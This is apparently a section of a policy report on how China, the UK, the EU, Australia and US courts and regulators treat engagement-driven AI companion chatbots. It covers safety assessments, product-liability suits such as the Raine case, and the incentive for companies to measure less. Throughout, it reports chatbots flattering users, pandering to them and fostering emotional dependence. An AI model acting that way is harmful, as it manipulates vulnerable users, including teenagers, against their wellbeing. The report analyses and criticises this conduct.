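Providers must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other triggers, and file it with the provincial internet regulator. The assessment must cover the number of users, how long they use the service, how the provider handles training data, and how it responds to users in crisis. The rules don't require retention figures, sycophancy tests or a comparison with people who stopped using the service. Providers write their own assessments, although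 regulators review the reports every year and can inspect providers' premises.

Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (just under $30,000), and it applies only when people's lives or health have been harmed. That fine is far too small to stop a company in the two-company game from switching to engagement, so regulators' power to suspend a service is a much stronger deterrent.

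### How Chinese companies responded

The largest companies removed features instead of redesigning them. ByteDance announced that it would shut down custom AI personas on July 15 in Doubao, which has over 300 million monthly users, and Alibaba began removing human-like agents from Qwen on July 10, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) reports that users protested the loss of their chat histories. One user told Fortune (2026) that the separation was as if their parents had forced them apart, "but I still miss him".

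ByteDance and Alibaba blamed uncertainty about the rules for their decision to end human-like AI agent features, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. That is plausible, since the rules set no threshold for "excessively pander" or "dependence". Singer and Sheehan (2026) had warned in February that the draft could impose significant new burdens on makers of companions and chatbots, in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

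The withdrawals seem to support Newsom's fear that strict rules lead companies to pull products instead of improving them, although ByteDance stayed in the market. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Moving the personas there probably makes it easier to argue that Doubao falls outside the rules, and gives regulators a smaller service to watch. The move doesn't show that ByteDance changed what it optimizes for in either app.

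### Free expression

A chatbot's replies are words, and American courts are skeptical of laws that regulate words based on their content. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children. Washington's list is open to a similar challenge, because whether praise is "excessive" depends on what the chatbot wrote. According to Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds.

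A rule about what a company optimizes for may be easier to defend in court than a list of banned sentences. If a state barred companies from using minors' session length as a reward signal, a chatbot could still praise a child's poem. But courts haven't settled whether choosing a training target is itself a form of expression, so a law drafted this way might still be struck down.

Some adults want a warm companion and know it is a chatbot. Bans on romantic role-play override their choice, which is harder to justify for adults than for a 13-year-old. Rules such as China's Article 19 take almost nothing away from these adults, since few people would choose a chatbot that makes it harder to leave.

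### Age checks and privacy

Rules that protect only minors depend on companies knowing which users are minors. California's duties toward minors apply when a company knows a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Oregon's law also covers users whom the company has reason to believe are minors, and the GUARD Act would require age checks for everyone.

Verifying every user's age with documents creates a record that links people's identities to an app in which they may discuss an illness or a marriage. Estimating age from behavior avoids collecting documents but makes mistakes. Suppose 10 million of a service's 100 million users are minors, and its software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. The software would flag 9 million minors, miss 1 million, and wrongly flag 4.5 million adults. A third of flagged users would therefore be adults who had to prove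 their age or accept a restricted product.

Lawmakers could reduce the need for age checks by giving everyone the protections that burden adults little, such as a ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving. They could then require age checks only for features that are acceptable for adults but not for children, such as romantic role-play. China's rules extend some protections to adults, but they also reduce privacy because providers must ask for information such as users' ages and emergency contacts and look for signs of dependence in how people use the service.

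### Assistants outside the definitions

The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a general assistant can affect people's relationships without presenting itself as a companion. The definitions treat such assistants differently. California's covers systems capable of meeting social needs, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that it could include chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because it remembers past conversations and isn't "used only" for productivity. Oregon's definition requires a system to be designed to simulate a relationship, remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustain personal conversations. An assistant that waits for the user to speak first probably wouldn't qualify. Proactive features like the ones Turley wants for ChatGPT could bring it within Oregon's definition if they asked how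 someone was coping with a divorce.

China's rules on companion chatbots exempt question-answering and work assistants that don't provide continuing emotional interaction. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the rules' definitions and propose combining a general test with a list of examples. They also want the rules to consider users' mental condition, because the current special protections identify vulnerable people by age alone and so give no extra protection to a lonely 40-year-old, for example.

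Another option is to regulate conversations instead of products. A law could apply its rules on emotional manipulation whenever a user discusses relationships or mental health, whichever assistant they are using. OpenAI already has software that detects signs of emotional reliance. Such a law would cover Doubao with or without its personas. It would also require companies to analyze the conversations that users most want to keep private, so the law would need to limit how long they keep the results and bar them from using them for advertising.

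## Duties of care, design codes and product liability

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A company under this duty has to work out what harm its product could cause, act to prevent it, and show a regulator or court what it did. A ban on a specific practice, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, is narrower. A company complies by removing that practice, even if the next version of its product holds people's attention in some other way.

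American judges sometimes explain "reasonable" with a formula from a 1947 shipping case. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a feature that urges teenagers to come back makes one in 10,000 of them seriously dependent. The figures are invented. With 5 million teenage users, that is 500 people, and at $20,000 each the expected harm is $10 million. If removing the feature would cost $3 million in lost revenue, keeping it is careless.

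The company can learn the probability of harm, P, only by measuring it, and a wellbeing trial of ordinary size would be too small to detect harm this rare. The company would have to look at flagged conversations, complaints and its heaviest users. Ignorance isn't a full defense, because courts usually ask what a company knew or should have known. The company's product metrics therefore become evidence for one side or the other.

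| Company record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| A dashboard that ranks versions by return visits | What the company was aiming for |
| A sycophancy test that the released version failed | That the company knew of the risk |
| An A/B test in which a less clingy version did nearly as well | That a safer design was available |
| A wellbeing panel with a limit set in advance | That the company took reasonable steps |

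### Britain and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to a general duty of care. Services must assess risks, reduce them and keep records, and can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also comes unusually close to regulating engagement, because services assessing risks to children must consider features that affect how much children use the service. The Act gives autoplay as an example.

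However, many chatbots fall outside the Act. It covers search services and services where users share content with each other, and a chatbot that only holds one-to-one conversations doesn't clearly belong to either group, as Lewis Silkin explains in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In February 2026, the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots.

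In March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The House of Commons rejected the proposal in April, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, instead lets ministers regulate illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Clyde & Co also describes a new offense that covers chatbots in general, while Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes offenses aimed at tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's account fits the Commons vote better.

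On November 24, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* reported that the government was still planning stronger chatbot rules. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, also found that 12% of adults who use chatbots had interacted with an AI character, and half of those felt emotionally connected to it. Rules on illegal content won't affect those relationships. The government's plans for children focus on sexually explicit features, and critics cited by the law firm CMS object that the plans overlook general companion apps that foster dependency.

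Ofcom's right to demand information is the power that would matter most for metrics. *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* explains that Ofcom can send platforms legally binding requests. If chatbots came fully within the Act, Ofcom could ask a company for the retention data and test results behind a release.

Britain also has an age-appropriate design code, the Children's Code, in force since 2020. It is based on data protection law and applies to online services that children are likely to use, including chatbots. Under one of its 15 standards, companies should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. A company that learned from a trial that its chatbot made teenagers lonelier would therefore struggle to justify further training on their conversations. California passed a similar code in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023 and again in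 2025, largely on free speech grounds.

In Australia, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, took effect for AI companions in March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Like most of the American laws, they regulate what a chatbot may say to a child but not what the company optimizes for. The Australian government promised a broader digital duty of care in November 2024, which could also cover design.

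### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

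Effects count as well as intentions, so a company couldn't defend itself just by saying it never meant to manipulate anyone. The threshold of significant harm is a greater obstacle for regulators. As with China's ban on excessive pandering, evidence that people became attached to a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, and the European Commission has begun to treat engagement features as a risk under the act. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram might break the rules, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that it was unclear whether the act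 covered standalone chatbots. The campaign group CCDH (2026) has asked the EU to clarify that it applies to all of them.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would close much of this gap. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change both.

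The first is the KIDS Act, proposed on September 17. Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", test for risks to children's wellbeing before launch, and monitor harm afterwards. By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations. Chatbot providers could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

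*Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why immediate approval would be a poor test of compliance. Kim, Xie and Yang showed 284 pairs of adolescents and parents matched chatbot replies in either a relational or a more transparent style. The adolescents rated the relational style higher for trust and emotional closeness, and those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and worse family relationships. The experiment can't show that chatbots caused those problems. But a company that chose the relational style because teenagers rated it highly would be adopting the design that Article 14 is most concerned with.

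Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, raises two harder problems. A provider has to test before launch for harm that may take months to appear, and the article doesn't expressly mention model training, which produces much of a system's behavior. The duty still covers training indirectly, since a provider is responsible for the system's behavior whatever its cause. The timing problem is more serious. A four-week trial could measure early signs such as sadness at the end of a conversation, but regulators would have to decide how much of an increase makes dependency "likely".

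The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair business practices and protect adults too. If a company intends its service's design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would, the company would have to let users switch off certain features. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists these as autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for regular use, and features that simulate personal relationships. It argues that a company's own data may settle what was foreseeable, because a company that refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it could not foresee the increase.

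The proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. European consumer law protects people from practices that distort such decisions, so a free chatbot that manipulates someone into continuing to use it could break the law without selling them anything.

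Off switches are a weak remedy if few people use them. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament have criticized the proposal for leaving the responsibility with users, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the choice of an opt-out a "historic mistake". With about $40 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI could be fined up to $2.4 billion. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

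### Suing over the design

In the United States, families suing chatbot companies have relied mainly on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Under a common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suing over the design helps plaintiffs avoid the argument that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

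Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. She claimed that the company had made its chatbots seem human and made them available to children without adequate safeguards.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

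Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They allege that GPT-4o's memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement fostered dependence, and that OpenAI rushed safety testing to launch ahead of a rival. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November.

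Those flags show how a measurement can help a plaintiff, because a company that detects danger and fails to act on it is in the weakest position. A company without the software could say it didn't know of the danger, although a lawyer would then ask why it didn't have the software.

A/B tests could matter even more, because the candidates a company rejects are working examples of alternative designs. OpenAI tested several other versions of GPT-4o before it released HH, the flattering one. In a suit over harm caused by HH, the test records would help show that OpenAI had alternatives and that staff had warned about the version it chose. HH isn't evidence about Adam's case, because it came out after his death.

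Proving that the design caused a particular death is harder. Trials like those in the section on wellbeing, which found small average effects, can't show what happened to one person. Complete chat logs help plaintiffs more, but the person may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in crisis.

### Verdicts against social media companies

Juries have accepted a similar theory about social media. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Her lawyers used internal documents about how much time Meta wanted people to spend on Instagram. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company had since moved away from such goals.

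The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and chatbots differ from feeds because they write their own messages instead of ranking other people's. That difference may make it easier to hold a chatbot company responsible for what users see. It also makes a free-speech defense more direct, because a court that orders a company to make its chatbot less affectionate is ordering it to change what the chatbot says.

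The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case based partly on misleading statements about safety. AI companies could face similar claims if their internal records contradict their public promises. OpenAI has said publicly that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If launch documents showed that it did, a state wouldn't need to prove that longer conversations hurt anyone.

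### What the FTC asked

In September 2025, the FTC sent orders on companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Besides its questions about measuring harm, the agency asked how each company makes money from user engagement, how it develops and approves characters, and how it uses the personal information people reveal in conversations.

Asking about both money and harm lets the FTC compare the answers. If a company reports that it reviews revenue per returning user every day and emotional dependence once a year, the FTC could tell without an expert on attachment that revenue guided the product.

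The orders rely on section 6(b), the FTC's power to study an industry, so they aren't accusations. They can also take years to produce results. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The questions may still influence companies sooner, because companies must answer truthfully and investigators can use the answers to open a case.

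### What companies changed

| Company | Legal pressure | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | UK data regulator's preliminary notice, October 2023 | A fuller risk assessment of its My AI chatbot |
| Character.AI | Families' lawsuits from 2024 | An end to open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 |
| OpenAI | The Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| ByteDance and Alibaba | China's rules, July 2026 | Removal of custom personas from their main assistants |

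Timing doesn't prove that legal pressure caused each change, though the link is fairly clear for Snap, since the regulator closed its case in May 2024 after reviewing the new assessment. Character.AI's change was drastic for a company whose product is open-ended conversation.

Each of the five companies changed a feature, a safeguard or a document, but none announced that it had stopped choosing versions by engagement. OpenAI came closest to changing what it measures. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. Clinicians had begun the work behind those tests before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit may only have hastened it.

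### The risk of measuring less

If a company's measurements can be used against it, its lawyers may advise it to measure less. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feature has a 20% chance of being harmful. A trial costs $40,000 and would reveal the harm, removing the feature would cost $5 million, and losing a lawsuit would cost $20 million. Without a trial, plaintiffs have little evidence and win 8% of the time.

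expected cost with a trial = $0.04 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $1.04 million

expected cost without a trial = 0.2 × 0.08 × $20 million = $0.32 million

The company saves money by not testing, unless plaintiffs' chance of winning when no test has been run rises above 26%. That could happen if, for example, courts treated the absence of testing as carelessness.

Court filings made public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that the company ended the work and kept the results to itself. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. The results resemble Allcott's, which makes them plausible but doesn't show why Meta stopped. A company can also have its lawyers commission research, which may keep the results out of court.

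Lawmakers can counter this by making testing compulsory, as the KIDS Act would. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), proposed in the US Senate, would require child safety by design and independent audits of AI chatbots. An auditor's report is harder to avoid than an internal study if the company can't choose what the auditor examines.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. The rule discourages companies from hiding studies but not from choosing not to run them, since a company can't disclose results it never collected.

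The directive also presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If courts treated the KIDS Act's testing duty as such a requirement, a company that skipped the tests would have to rebut that presumption. But the directive compensates psychological harm only if it is medically recognized, so a user whose chatbot left them lonelier but not ill would have no claim.
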